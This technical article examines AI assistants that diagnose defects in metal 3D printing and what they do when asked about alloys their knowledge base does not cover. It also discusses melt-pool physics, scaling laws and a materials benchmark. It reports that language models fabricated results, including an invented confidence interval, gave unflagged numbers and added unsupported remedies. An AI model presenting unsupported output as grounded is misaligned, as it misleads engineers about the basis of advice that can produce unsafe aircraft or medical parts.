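# When a manufacturing-defect assistant advises on materials outside its curated knowledge base: risks, warnings and tests

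## How a defect assistant works and what happens when a material is missing

A defect assistant is an AI system that identifies a defect in a manufactured part, explains its cause and recommends a change to the process, material or later treatment that should remove or reduce it. It draws on a knowledge base, a store of defect records, papers or tested models that people have selected and checked. A large language model, a program that generates text from patterns in a large body of writing, puts the contents of the knowledge base into ordinary prose. The model can also write about materials that the knowledge base doesn't cover, but nobody has checked those answers.

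Metal 3D printing is a good place to study this because the right machine settings depend heavily on the alloy. *AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes an assistant for a single stainless steel, 316L. When an engineer asks what to expect at a laser power of 300 watts and a scan speed of 800 millimetres per second, the assistant predicts "balling", a defect in which the molten metal breaks up into beads. It explains that the pool of molten metal will be 2.76 times as long as it is wide, and that pools that long tend to break up. If the engineer then asks for better settings at the same power, it suggests speeds between about 430 and 690 mm/s.

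Suppose the engineer asks the same question about AlSi10Mg, an aluminium alloy. The knowledge base holds nothing on aluminium, but without a safeguard the language model can still answer that the melt pool will be long and unstable, that balling is likely and that a speed near 600 mm/s should help. This answer names the same defect as the answer for the steel, with a similar reason and a similar kind of number. However, the steel answer is based on 279 simulations of that steel, while the aluminium answer is based on whatever the model learned about aluminium printing in training. The aluminium answer may be right, but the engineer can't tell from reading it.

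Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani measured how readily a language model fills such a gap. They cut the model (Claude Opus 4.5, since overtaken by newer models) off from its simulations, gave it a one-line description of its role and repeated their questions about 316L. Of 505 requests for predictions or settings, 90% still got numbers, a defect verdict or a recommendation. Most of these answers were hedged, but none included a warning that no predictive model had been used. When the assistant kept its original instructions but still had no simulations, 17.5% of all runs contained invented results, including one with a 90% confidence interval. The experiment removed the simulations for a known alloy, whereas an assistant asked about a missing material still has its simulations but they don't cover that material. The reader of the answer is in much the same position in both cases.

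### How the printer makes a part, and how it goes wrong

In laser powder bed fusion, the machine spreads a thin layer of metal powder, a laser melts the regions that belong to the part, the metal solidifies, and the cycle repeats until the part is complete. Layers are typically 20 to 100 micrometres thick, according to *Laser Powder Bed Fusion of Dissimilar Metal Materials*, a 2023 review. Ho, Ladani and Razmi (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of the Process Window for Laser Powder-Bed Fusion*, list four common settings that control how much energy goes in: laser power, scan speed, hatch spacing (the distance between neighbouring laser tracks) and layer thickness. Engineers often fold the four into one number, the energy density:

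E = P / (v × h × t)

Here P is the power, v the speed, h the hatch spacing and t the layer thickness. Raising the power from 150 to 250 watts at 800 mm/s, with a hatch spacing of 0.1 mm, increases E by two thirds. According to figures in *Advanced Numerical Modeling of Powder Bed Fusion*, a 2026 review, that change enlarges the melt pool by 40 to 60%.

Energy per millimetre alone does not determine whether a track is sound. For 316L, AgentAM predicts a sound track at 320 watts and 630 mm/s but balling at 400 watts and 800 mm/s, although both settings deliver about half a joule per millimetre.

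Too little energy leaves the melt pool too narrow or too shallow to join the neighbouring track or the layer below. This creates irregular, sharp-edged voids called lack-of-fusion pores. Too much energy boils the metal, and the vapour opens a deep, narrow cavity called a keyhole. When the keyhole collapses, it traps bubbles that leave rounder pores. Ramirez, Banuelos and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Process Parameters and Process Defects on the Flexural Fatigue Life*, measured the shape of both types in titanium samples. On a scale where a perfect circle scores 1, keyhole pores averaged 0.76 and lack-of-fusion pores 0.63.

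Balling is harder to attribute to too much or too little energy. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani attribute it to a melt pool so elongated that it breaks up, as a thin stream of water breaks into drops. On their map for 316L at 300 watts, the fix is to slow the laser, which adds energy. *Laser Powder Bed Fusion of Dissimilar Metal Materials* attributes balling to too much energy, which throws out droplets that land on the surface and make the next layer uneven, so that beads form. On that account, the fix is to reduce the energy. Both explanations may be right for their own alloys and settings, but an assistant that applies the wrong one will advise the engineer to raise the energy when it should be lowered, or the reverse.

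The remaining defects come from heat and contraction. The laser heats a small spot very fast, and the spot cools almost as fast. As the metal cools, it contracts and pulls against the metal around it. Some of the resulting stress stays in the part and can bend it, peel its layers apart or crack them. Increasing the laser power from 150 to 250 watts raises the peak residual stress by 25 to 35%, according to *Advanced Numerical Modeling of Powder Bed Fusion*.

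Remedies include treatments after printing as well as changes to the laser settings. Ramirez and colleagues kept their titanium samples at 600 °C for two hours in a vacuum to relieve the stress. Hot isostatic pressing treats pores by squeezing a hot part under high gas pressure until most internal pores close. *Functional Materials for Additive Manufacturing*, a 2026 review, rates the method highly but adds that a further heat treatment afterwards has caused blistering in some alloys. Advice about treatments after printing can therefore also be wrong for a particular material.

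The process window is the range of settings that yields acceptably sound parts. It varies between alloys because they absorb laser light and conduct heat differently. Ramirez and colleagues printed the titanium alloy Ti-6Al-4V at the machine maker's nominal 280 watts and 1200 mm/s and found almost no pores. *Laser Powder Bed Fusion Additive Manufacturing of a CoCrFeNiCu High-Entropy Alloy* (2025) reports a window of 84 to 225 watts and 250 to 433 mm/s for CoCrFeNiCu, an experimental alloy of five metals. The titanium setting is above both ranges, on the side of the window where the experiments produced balling.

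### From question to answer

Most defect assistants match the terms in a question against the knowledge base, fetch any entries under those terms and pass them to a language model, which writes the answer. An uncovered material is one for which the knowledge base holds no evidence relevant to the question. What happens to a question about such a material depends mostly on the matching step.

A defect assistant can store its knowledge in an ontology, a formal map of a field's concepts and the relations between them that a computer can query. Hasan, Habibor Rahman and colleagues (2023) built one for metal printing from the research literature in *Process Defects Knowledge Modeling in Laser Powder Bed Fusion Additive Manufacturing*. It holds 31 defects and 45 possible causes, and records which causes lead to which defects and which defects lead to others. A query can follow these links backwards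 from a pore in a finished part to what may have produced it. Bahreini and Hammad use the same design for concrete in *Integrating Ontology and LLMs for Diagnosis and Repair of Concrete Surface Defects*, supplying the language model GPT-4o with relations and thresholds.

In *A Knowledge-Driven LLM-Based Decision-Support System*, Shahriar and Rahman (2026) combine a language model with an ontology of 27 defect types for laser powder bed fusion. Users can ask questions in everyday language. The system explains the defect with support from the literature, lists its causes, and gives guidance on reducing it. A separate module interprets microscope images using written descriptors of the defects.

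Shahriar and Rahman compared four configurations, and the complete system did best, with a macro-average F1 of 0.808. F1 combines precision (the share of the system's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the true labels that the system finds). The macro average counts rare defects as much as common ones. The score is respectable for naming defects, but it does not measure whether a remedy works.

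A weakness of organising an ontology by defect is that a lookup for lack of fusion succeeds whichever alloy the question names, unless the builders made the material a condition of the entry. The general cause in the entry, too little energy, will usually hold for the new alloy too. But the engineer also wants a number, and if the entry has none for that alloy, the language model can supply one that did not come from the ontology.

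The other common design keeps the literature as text. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches stored passages relevant to a question and the language model answers from them. Awan, Pickert and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Defect Reasoning*, did this with 50 open-access papers on one alloy, Ti-6Al-4V. Their system works as follows:

- Preparation removes references, tables and figure descriptions and cuts the remaining text into overlapping passages of about 220 words.
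- Rules pick out sentences with patterns such as "leads to" and turn them into a graph, in which links run between settings, physical mechanisms and defects. Each link keeps a pointer to the passages behind it.
- A question goes to the graph first. If its terms match, the system ranks the linked passages by their similarity to the question. If nothing matches, it falls back on ordinary text search across all the passages.
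- A small language model, Mistral-7B, receives the best passages and an instruction to answer from them alone.

On ten test questions, Awan and colleagues report a recall of 0.9667 and a precision of 0.6167 for defect labels. The passages nearly always covered the relevant defect, but they also covered many others. Accuracy on process parameters was lower than recall, at 0.7222, which they attribute to this information being scattered through papers. Discarding the tables, where papers often list their settings, probably contributed too.

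The scores warrant some caution. The paper's question-by-question results show a recall of 1.00 on all ten questions, which cannot average to the reported 0.9667, and precision values that average about 0.55. Awan and colleagues also list the small question set and the single alloy as limitations.

The paper does not test the system on another alloy, but the system's design gives a fair idea of what would happen. Suppose a user asks why high laser power causes porosity in AlSi10Mg, an aluminium alloy. The graph has entries for laser power and porosity, so the graph search would very likely succeed. If it failed, the text search would still return the closest passages it had, because it ranks passages by similarity and the paper describes no minimum similarity score. Either way, Mistral-7B would receive passages about titanium. The instruction to answer only from the evidence would not prevent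 the error, since a model that follows it exactly will present titanium evidence as an answer about aluminium. A milder version of this problem appears in the paper's worked example, which asks about keyhole porosity in laser powder bed fusion generally but draws its answer from papers on a single alloy.

People often propose retrieval to stop language models from inventing answers. In this case the model would have invented nothing, but its advice would still lack support for the alloy in question.

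AgentAM prevents this by checking the material. Its knowledge base is a set of formulas that Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani fitted to the 279 simulations. The software that runs the formulas takes the material as an input, along with power and speed, and returns an error if the material is not 316L steel. In all 25 test runs that named another alloy (for example, "Predict spatter for AlSi10Mg at 300 W and 800 mm/s"), the assistant declined to report steel numbers for it.

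Even when the knowledge base covers an alloy, part of an answer can come from outside it. For 316L at 400 watts and 800 mm/s, AgentAM's formulas predict balling. In a transcript that Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani reproduce, the language model gives this diagnosis and, in the same short paragraph, adds its own unsupported advice to reduce the power or increase the speed. By the same formulas, 316L has no defect-free setting at 800 mm/s or above at any power in the simulated range, so neither change can work, alone or combined.

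Some systems calculate defect risk instead of looking it up. The agent in *Agentic Additive Manufacturing Alloy Evaluation* (2025) takes an alloy's composition and computes a map of the settings that risk lack of fusion. It has done this for known alloys, for variants of Inconel and 316L without molybdenum, and for a new composition that a language model proposed. It can therefore assess alloys well beyond those in any catalogue of past builds. But the map covers only one defect, and there are no parts to check it against if nobody has printed the alloy.

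### Four possible responses

When the alloy is missing, a defect assistant can do four things.

The assistant can answer from general knowledge. An engineer who asks about pores in AlSi10Mg then gets a cause and a pair of settings, with no indication that they come from the language model's training. The disconnected AgentAM runs suggest that a language model does this by default, so developers have to design the assistant deliberately if they want it to respond differently.

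The assistant can answer from general knowledge and flag the answer, visibly stating that some or all of it goes beyond the knowledge base. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani chose this approach for questions outside the scope of their formulas. Their assistant may use general knowledge if it labels it, but may not attach model numbers. The engineer still gets an answer and knows where it came from.

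The assistant can answer just the part of a question that its knowledge base covers. When one AgentAM user asked for a prediction at 300 watts and 800 mm/s with a laser beam 100 micrometres wide, the assistant said that its formulas do not include beam width and made the prediction using power and speed. For AlSi10Mg, it might explain the general mechanism behind a type of pore without giving any settings. A partial answer works only if the assistant identifies what is not covered, and it sometimes fails to. In 50 runs with conditions that the formulas do not include, it pointed out the gap in 86%. When the question named a particular printer, the EOS M290, it did so in none of five runs, and one of those answers named the printer as if the prediction applied to that machine.

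Finally, it can refer the question to a human specialist or a physical test and offer no remedy itself. The test can be small. The experiments on CoCrFeNiCu began with two sets of nine single laser tracks, which were enough to mark out a first process window before anyone printed a solid block.

A system can also combine these responses. AgentAM's software blocks the calculation for another alloy, but the language model around it can still give a general answer with a label.

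### What a wrong remedy costs

The mildest result is a build that visibly fails. The workshop loses powder, machine time and a part, and has to try again. Ho and colleagues describe finding a process window by experiment as costly and slow because it takes repeated printing and failure analysis. Every bad suggestion adds another round of both. Raising the energy to fix lack of fusion can also produce keyhole pores, so the engineer may swap one defect for another and blame the wrong cause.

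Bad advice about powder can injure people directly. Fine aluminium, titanium and magnesium powders burn fiercely, and a cloud of them in air can explode. Handling rules adequate for steel powder may be dangerous for these metals, and water can make their fires worse. A question about a defect can easily lead to advice on handling powder, for example when the suggested remedy is to dry, sieve or reuse it.

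Hidden flaws are probably the most serious risk, since laser powder bed fusion makes parts for aircraft and medical use. Lack-of-fusion voids may not be visible to the naked eye, as Ramirez and colleagues note, although a microscope or CT scan reveals them. Their sharp edges start cracks under repeated loading. *Functional Materials for Additive Manufacturing* cites fatigue lives 10 to 100 times shorter than those of fully dense material, so a part that should survive a million load cycles might break after 10,000 to 100,000.

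A density check also can't confirm on its own that a remedy worked. One of the settings that Ramirez and colleagues chose from inside the process window gave titanium samples about as dense as those from the machine maker's nominal setting, but with significantly more internal defects. An engineer who followed an unsupported remedy and found normal density could reasonably conclude that the advice had worked, even if the part had more internal defects.

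## Working out whether a remedy carries over from one alloy to another

A remedy for a printing defect works by changing something physical, such as the depth of the melt pool or the amount of gas the metal absorbs. It carries over to another alloy only if the defect has the same cause in that alloy and the alloy responds to the change in the same way. The defect's appearance is often not enough to confirm either condition.

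Round pores in 316L steel usually come from a collapsing keyhole, so the remedy is to reduce the laser's power or speed it up. In AlSi10Mg, round pores may instead contain hydrogen. Molten aluminium dissolves far more hydrogen than solid aluminium, so metal melted from damp powder releases bubbles as it freezes. The remedy in that case is to dry the powder, and turning down the laser may just add lack-of-fusion pores. Gan, Kafka and colleagues (2021), in *Universal scaling laws of keyhole stability and porosity in 3D printing*, list hydrogen as one of several causes of porosity and note that it is hard to work out what each contributes to the pores in a finished part.

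Beads along a track are a similar case. Researchers disagree about whether too little or too much energy causes them, and Hanemann (2022), in *Usability and limitations of dimensionless scaling laws in Laser Powder Bed Fusion*, suggests that this is because two different processes leave similar lumps. Balling occurs at low power and high speed, when the laser melts the powder but barely melts the metal underneath. The liquid has little to cling to and pulls itself into beads, and more energy fixes this. Humping occurs at high speed when there is a keyhole, as a fast jet of liquid runs backwards from the keyhole and piles up at the end of the melt pool. In laser welding, humps begin at lower speeds as the power goes up, so more power makes them worse. Slowing the laser should help in both cases, at some risk of keyhole pores, but raising the power reduces balling and worsens humping.

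### The properties that matter

Absorptivity is the share of the laser light that the metal takes in. The property table in Gan and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials for Universal scaling laws of keyhole stability and porosity* gives 33% for a flat pool of molten 316 steel, 26% for Ti-6Al-4V and 1% for the aluminium alloy 6061. A keyhole raises these figures considerably, because light bounces between its walls and the metal absorbs some of it at each bounce.

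Thermal diffusivity measures how quickly heat spreads through a metal. Near the melting point, it is about 14 times as high in 6061 as in 316, so heat leaves the laser spot much faster in 6061.

An alloy's melting point limits heat treatments after printing as well as laser settings. According to Gan and colleagues' table, 6061 begins to melt at about 600 °C, the temperature at which Ramirez and colleagues relieved the stress in their titanium samples. Using the titanium treatment on a 6061 part could ruin it.

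An alloy's freezing range is the gap between the temperatures at which it starts and finishes solidifying. Within this gap, thin films of liquid separate the solid grains, and the contracting metal can pull the grains apart. This is hot cracking, and a wider range generally makes it more likely. But the handbook figure can mislead. Alloy 6061 is the one known for cracking, yet its range in the same table is only 42 °C, compared with 65 °C for 316 and 56 °C for Ti-6Al-4V. The table's values describe slow cooling, whereas a printed track cools very fast, and the last of the liquid can survive to much lower temperatures.

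Some alloys also contain elements that boil off easily. The high-strength aluminium alloy 7075 contains zinc and magnesium, which boil at about 900 °C and 1,100 °C respectively, while aluminium boils at about 2,500 °C. Extra laser energy can therefore change the part's composition, and the vapour can leave pores.

316L gets little of its strength from heat treatment, but 6061, 7075 and many nickel alloys get much of theirs from fine particles that form during a controlled heat treatment. Any hot process that closes pores or relieves stress in these alloys may therefore also change their strength.

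### One laser setting in three metals

A calculation shows how much these differences matter. Suppose the laser runs at 300 watts and 800 mm/s, with a beam radius of 50 micrometres, a hatch spacing of 0.1 mm and layers of 0.03 mm. The energy density is

E = P / (v × h × t) = 300 / (800 × 0.1 × 0.03) = 125 joules per cubic millimetre.

This is the same for every metal, because nothing in the formula refers to the metal.

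Normalised enthalpy does take the metal into account. King and colleagues (2014), in *Observation of keyhole-mode laser melting in laser powder-bed fusion additive manufacturing*, used 316L to identify the conditions under which ordinary melting gives way to keyhole melting. The criterion that engineers associate with this work is

normalised enthalpy = A × P / (π × ρ × c × Tm × √(D × v × a³))

where:

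- A is the absorptivity, P the laser power and v the scan speed
- ρ is the density of the metal
- c is its heat capacity, the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree
- Tm is its melting temperature in kelvin (for an alloy, the liquidus, above which everything is liquid)
- D is its thermal diffusivity
- a is the radius of the laser beam.

*An Automated Fully-Computational Framework to Construct Printability Maps* (2023) also describes the criterion as using density, heat capacity and liquidus temperature. The top of the fraction is the power the metal absorbs. The bottom is roughly the power needed to heat the surface under the moving beam to its melting point.

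Gan and colleagues' table covers 316, Ti-6Al-4V and 6061 but not AlSi10Mg, so 6061 represents aluminium here. 316L is a lower-carbon version of 316. The heat capacity and diffusivity are for solid metal at the liquidus temperature.

| | 316 steel | Ti-6Al-4V | Aluminium 6061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density (kg/m³) | 7,950 | 4,420 | 2,705 |
| Heat capacity (J/kg·K) | 834 | 788 | 1,170 |
| Liquidus temperature (K) | 1,723 | 1,933 | 915 |
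| Thermal diffusivity (mm²/s) | 5.3 | 7.9 | 75 |
| Absorptivity of a flat melt | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Energy density (J/mm³) | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Normalised enthalpy | 3.8 | 4.1 | 0.12 |

For steel, the top of the fraction is 0.33 × 300 = 99 watts and the bottom is 26 watts, which gives 3.8. The bottom is 19 watts for titanium and 25 watts for aluminium. Aluminium is light and melts at a low temperature, but it conducts heat away so fast that it needs about as much power as steel. Nearly all of the difference between the steel and aluminium ratios comes from absorption, since steel absorbs 99 watts and aluminium absorbs 3.

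Gan and colleagues melted 6061 and produced deep keyholes in it with 416 watts at 600 mm/s, although the figure of 0.12, taken literally, means that the aluminium would not melt. *On the influence of powder particle size on single-track formation* (2025), using a similar formula, places the start of melting at a normalised enthalpy of 1. The absorptivity of 1% applies to a flat liquid surface, but the surface doesn't stay flat.

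To allow for this, they simulated 30 cases in titanium and 6061 and fitted a formula for how much light the metal absorbs once a cavity forms:

absorptivity = 0.7 × [1 − exp(−0.6 × X)]

X = A × P / (π × ρ × c × (Tm − T0) × v × a²)

Here A is still the flat-surface value and T0 is the starting temperature (20 °C, or 293 K, in this example). They then use the corrected absorptivity to calculate what they call the keyhole number, Ke, which is the normalised enthalpy with Tm − T0 in place of Tm. When Ke is below 1.4, the metal melts without a keyhole; between 1.4 and 6 it is in transition, and above 6 it is in full keyhole mode.

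At the example setting, the corrected absorptivity is 44% for steel, 51% for titanium and 9% for aluminium, and the keyhole numbers are 6.1, 9.6 and 1.7 respectively. At the same 125 joules per cubic millimetre, steel is therefore on the edge of keyhole mode, titanium is well inside it, and aluminium has barely begun to form a cavity.

But the aluminium result depends heavily on the assumed absorptivity, which differs between polished plate, rough plate and powder. If the flat-surface absorptivity were 10% instead of 1%, the keyhole number would be 9.5, about the same as titanium's.

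Suppose the part has lack-of-fusion pores and an assistant recommends 20% more power. That raises the energy density by 20% in all three metals. The keyhole number rises by more, because a deeper cavity also absorbs more light. It goes from 6.1 to 8.1 in steel, from 9.6 to 12.5 in titanium and from 1.7 to 2.4 in aluminium (or from 9.5 to 12.3 with the higher absorptivity). Gan and colleagues saw almost no keyhole porosity at keyhole numbers below about 16, and chaotic keyholes above 30. So the advice is probably safe in all three metals, but titanium has less room for a second increase, and in aluminium the change may be too small to help. *Keyhole fluctuation and pore formation mechanisms during laser powder bed fusion* (Huang, Fleming and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that keyhole pores can start in the transition regime, so staying below 16 doesn't guarantee that none will form.

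"Raise the energy input" is also incomplete advice for a single alloy. Doubling the power, halving the speed or halving the hatch spacing each doubles the energy density. But if the absorptivity stays the same, doubling the power raises the keyhole number by 100%, halving the speed raises it by 41%, and halving the hatch spacing doesn't change it. An engineer who wants to fill the gaps between tracks without deepening the keyhole should therefore narrow the hatch spacing.

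Comparing keyhole numbers between papers takes care. *A rapid experimental workflow for studying melt track scaling* (2024) reports that keyhole melting in steel begins at a normalised enthalpy of around 50, compared with Gan and colleagues' 6. Most of the gap arises because the 2024 paper measures the beam by a width half as large and puts π inside the square root. Converted to Gan and colleagues' convention, 50 becomes about 10. A defect assistant that took the formula from one paper and the threshold from another could be wrong by a factor of five without any visible sign of error.

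Experiments on AlSi10Mg itself run into the same difficulty with absorption. In *The influence of beam focus during laser powder bed fusion* (2021), researchers tested 57 settings and inferred the absorptivity from the melt pools. Of the 21 pools in transition or keyhole mode, nine implied an absorptivity above 80%, higher than the limits others had measured during printing. *On the influence of powder particle size on single-track formation* also infers absorptivity, using the value for each powder that best fits the settings at which single tracks stop fusing properly. In both studies, researchers had to print AlSi10Mg to obtain the absorptivity for the formula.

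Modelers often fit simulation parameters to experiments, even for familiar metals. The simulation in *Laser powder-bed fusion additive manufacturing* (2015) used a constant absorptivity of 0.35 because that value agreed best with experiment. Changing it altered the melt pool's depth but hardly its width.

### Where familiar advice fails

When a steel part cracks, an engineer might reasonably adjust the laser power and speed or preheat the build plate. These changes rarely stop cracking in the aluminium alloys 7075 and 6061. As these alloys freeze, their grains grow as long columns with liquid trapped between them, and the columns tear apart as the metal shrinks. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Laser melting modes in metal powder bed fusion additive manufacturing*, say that hot cracking largely restricts the process to weldable alloys. In a 2017 *Nature* paper, Martin and colleagues prevented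 the cracking by adding tiny particles to the powder. New grains formed on these particles, and the resulting small, rounded grains tolerated the shrinkage. A search through laser settings would probably not have found this remedy.

A calculation can miss the risk of cracking as easily as a language model can. The agent in *Agentic Additive Manufacturing Alloy Evaluation* mapped the lack-of-fusion region for Aluminium 7050, a close relative of 7075. An engineer could choose a setting outside that region, fuse the powder completely and still get a cracked part.

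Avoiding keyhole melting is a sensible way to prevent pores, but Zhao and colleagues point out that keyhole melting can also refine the grains and reduce cracking. In a crack-prone alloy, an engineer who avoids it to prevent pores may therefore make cracking worse.

Copper is hard to melt with the infrared lasers most of these printers use because it reflects infrared light. According to *Agentic Additive Manufacturing Alloy Evaluation*, its absorptivity ranges from around 5% to 90% depending on the power and laser conditions. The agent estimates absorptivity from electrical resistivity, which gives a little under 5% for copper at room temperature. That is reasonable for a flat surface but far too low once a keyhole has formed. So when copper fails to fuse, a modest increase in power may do very little, since the surface reflects nearly all of the extra light. A somewhat larger increase may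 open a keyhole, after which the metal absorbs most of the beam and the energy is too high. Switching to a green laser addresses the cause more directly, because copper absorbs green light much better.

Pores that hot isostatic pressing appears to have closed can reopen later. Zhao and colleagues explain that a keyhole pore may be empty or full of gas, depending on the powder and the atmosphere in the printer. Pressing can close an empty pore for good. Argon doesn't dissolve in metal, so pressing only shrinks an argon-filled pore until it is very small. If the part is later heated in a furnace at normal pressure, the metal softens and the gas can push the pore open again. This would fit the reports of blistering in *Functional Materials for Additive Manufacturing*. 316L needs no strengthening heat treatment after pressing, so its pores will usually stay shut, but pores may reopen in an alloy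 that does need one, perhaps after the part has passed inspection.

Stress relief can cause the defect it is meant to prevent. In nickel alloys with a lot of aluminium and titanium, the heating also makes hardening particles form, sometimes before the stress has relaxed. The metal becomes harder and less able to stretch while still under tension, and it may crack, which welders call strain-age cracking. The advice "relieve the stress before cutting the part off the plate" is sound for Ti-6Al-4V, but for these nickel alloys the heating rate and temperature need to come from work on the specific alloy.

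### What does carry over

It would be a mistake to conclude that every alloy needs its own advice from scratch. Gan and colleagues filmed keyholes with X-rays in 316, Ti-6Al-4V and 6061, at powers from 100 to 520 watts and speeds from 300 to 1,200 mm/s. They divided the depth of each keyhole by the beam radius and plotted the result against the keyhole number. All three metals fell close to one straight line:

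depth / beam radius = 0.4 × (Ke − 1.4)

None of the usual versions of energy density brought the metals together in this way.

An engineer can use this law to convert a setting from one alloy to another. At 300 watts and 800 mm/s, it gives a keyhole about 95 micrometres deep in steel and 165 micrometres deep in titanium. To get the steel depth in titanium at the same speed, the engineer would reduce the power to about 225 watts, a useful starting point that requires no test prints. The same calculation for 6061 aluminium gives between about 220 and 590 watts, depending on whether the flat-surface absorptivity is 10% or 1%. The law may well hold for aluminium, but the engineer can't get a usable power setting from it until someone has measured the absorptivity.

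Other researchers have found similar patterns. *A dimensionless number for predicting universal processing* (2021) combines settings and material properties to identify where parts reach their highest density, with evidence from eight metals and alloy systems. In *AI Buckingham* (2026), an AI system searched 90 X-ray measurements from several materials for the combination of variables that best predicts keyhole depth, and found an equivalent of the keyhole number. This is good support for the form of the law, but it can't show that the law extends to alloys that weren't measured.

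Hanemann tested the idea more severely by printing single tracks in five alloys: Inconel 718 (a nickel alloy), maraging steel, 316L, Ti-6Al-4V and AlSi10Mg. A version of normalised enthalpy could not predict melt pool size on its own, so she added the Péclet number, which compares how fast the laser moves with how fast heat spreads. The combination predicted depth to within 32% and width to within 20% in keyhole mode. It also gave a common process window for the iron, nickel and titanium alloys, but she could not confirm that window for AlSi10Mg.

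Hanemann leaves the reason open. One possible reason is that her depth formula stops working at low Péclet numbers. At the example setting, the Péclet number is about 15 for steel, 10 for titanium and 1 for 6061. Another is latent heat, the energy needed to melt a solid that is already at its melting point. Gan and colleagues leave it out of their derivation because they consider it much smaller than the energy needed to heat the metal to its melting point. In their table, it is about a fifth of that energy for steel and titanium but about half for 6061. *An Automated Fully-Computational Framework to Construct Printability Maps* and *High-throughput Alloy and Process Design for Metal Additive Manufacturing* (2023), which both use these criteria to screen alloys, add latent heat back in.

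Aluminium and copper are often the exceptions. Advanced Science News' *Understanding and Controling Thermal History during Metal 3D Printing* describes scaling laws that researchers built from measurements on Ti-6Al-4V, 316L and Inconel 625. The researchers warned that the laws may not work well for copper, aluminium and gold, which conduct heat well and absorb little light. An assistant whose knowledge base covers steel and titanium can therefore advise much more reliably on a new nickel alloy than on a new aluminium one, at least about melt-pool depth. For questions about cracking, the nickel alloy could easily be harder.

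Some advice avoids the problem because it depends on the shape of the melt pool and not directly on the metal. Pak and Barati Farimani (2025), in *AdditiveLLM*, use this rule for lack of fusion:

(hatch spacing / pool width)² + (layer thickness / pool depth)² ≤ 1

Neighbouring tracks should fuse if (hatch spacing ÷ track width)² + (layer thickness ÷ track depth)² is no more than 1. Suppose a test track is 120 micrometres wide and 80 deep. With a hatch spacing of 100 micrometres and a layer thickness of 30, the sum is 0.84 and the tracks should fuse. If the same settings in another alloy give a track 100 micrometres wide and 50 deep, the sum is 1.36 and they won't. Narrowing the hatch spacing to 75 micrometres brings the sum down to 0.92. The same rule and remedy apply to both alloys, and one test track in the new alloy gives the width and depth needed for the calculation.

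Some rules about shape carry over less well between alloys. Pak and Barati Farimani predict balling when the melt pool is more than π (about 3.14) times as long as it is wide, and note that the limit varies with the material. AgentAM predicts balling in 316L at a ratio of 2.76, where the general rule would predict none.

Hanemann describes two remedies for keyhole pores at the ends of tracks, which differ in how easily they carry over to another alloy. When the laser slows down to turn but keeps the same power, it delivers too much energy and the keyhole deepens. Gan and colleagues' law doesn't apply at these points, because the melt pool hasn't settled. The printer can lower the power as the laser slows, but someone has to calculate the right reduction for each material and setting. It can also use "skywriting", in which the laser switches off while the mirrors turn and comes back on at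 full speed. Skywriting removes the slow section, so it needs no number specific to the alloy. It doesn't prevent every defect at the end of a track, since a keyhole can still collapse when the beam switches off.

### A test for a single remedy

An engineer can check a proposed remedy in three steps:

1. Name the mechanism. What is causing the defect in this alloy, and what would the remedy change?
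2. List the properties that the mechanism depends on, including any that could cause side effects.
3. Check whether the new alloy shares them. If it does, the remedy probably carries over. If only the size of the effect differs, keep the direction of the advice and get a new number. If the mechanism itself may be different, treat the remedy as unsupported.

Most remedies for pores in 316L should carry over to 304L, a closely related stainless steel. The two steels absorb light, conduct heat and melt in much the same way, so even the numerical values in the remedies should be close.

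It is harder to work out whether a remedy carries over to AlSi10Mg. Suppose an assistant that covers only 316L sees beads along an AlSi10Mg track and suggests slowing the laser from 800 to 600 mm/s. The engineer first needs to know whether this is balling or humping. A cross-section of the track can help, because a balling track barely penetrates the metal below, while a humping track usually has a deep pool with grooves along its sides. The engineer then needs to compare the alloys' properties, including absorptivity, thermal diffusivity and surface tension. In Gan and colleagues' table, 6061 has about half the surface tension of 316, and the other two properties differ far more. AlSi10Mg is probably much closer to 6061 than to steel on all three.

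Slowing the laser should help with either kind of bead, but the figure of 600 mm/s doesn't carry over because it depends on properties that differ between the steel and the aluminium. The engineer could find a new speed by running a few single tracks at different speeds, then section those tracks to check that the slower ones don't contain keyhole pores.

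## What language models get right and wrong about alloys

In recent tests, language models did far better at explaining how alloys behave than at supplying a number for one alloy in one condition. An engineer who asks a model for an AlSi10Mg scan speed instead of running test tracks might still get a good answer, because the model's training text includes a great deal of published metallurgy.

### Two hundred alloy tasks

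*Benchmarking language models and agents for scientific reasoning in evolving materials laboratories* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces MatScope, a benchmark of 200 tasks built from published research, mostly on aluminium alloys and high-entropy alloys (mixtures of several metals in similar amounts). The study tested eleven model deployments on it, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The models had no search tool or documents, so they answered from general knowledge.

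Each task describes an alloy and its processing history and asks for several targets, such as a measurement, a ranking, an explanation or a choice between options. The tasks contain 1,124 targets in total, or between five and six per task. Each target earns a grade from 0 to 5. Software checks the numbers, and another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, grades the explanations. The task score is a weighted combination of these grades, capped at 20% if the answer makes no claim specific enough to distinguish this material from others.

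Numerical grading is fairly strict. In one task, the true particle diameter was 125 nanometres, and answers of 100 and 150 each earned 3 out of 5.

Average task scores ranged from 58.59% to 68.75%. Complete success, which means meeting the pass rule that the benchmark sets for each task, ranged from 13.5% to 19.0%, or 27 to 38 tasks out of 200. That sounds worse than it is. If a task needs five correct parts and a model has a 70% chance of getting each one right, it will complete only 17% of such tasks. The breakdown by type of task is more informative:

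| What the tasks ask for | Tasks | Lowest and highest score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic quantities and units | 2 | 100 |
| Limits of inference: claiming no more than the measurements support | 9 | 72.29–92.67 |
| Applying calculations and knowing when they are valid | 25 | 67.15–75.50 |
| Bounded transfer: which relationships survive a change of material or process | 15 | 64.90–76.25 |
| Combining findings from several sources | 8 | 63.60–77.64 |
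| Matching a result to the right composition and treatment | 28 | 59.80–70.26 |
| Linking atoms, particles and grains to the properties of a part | 37 | 58.38–73.59 |
| Following a material through its processing | 24 | 54.95–69.30 |
| Choosing a material or process under several constraints | 27 | 49.46–62.58 |
| Quantitative comparison: size, direction and baseline of a difference | 25 | 40.47–53.46 |

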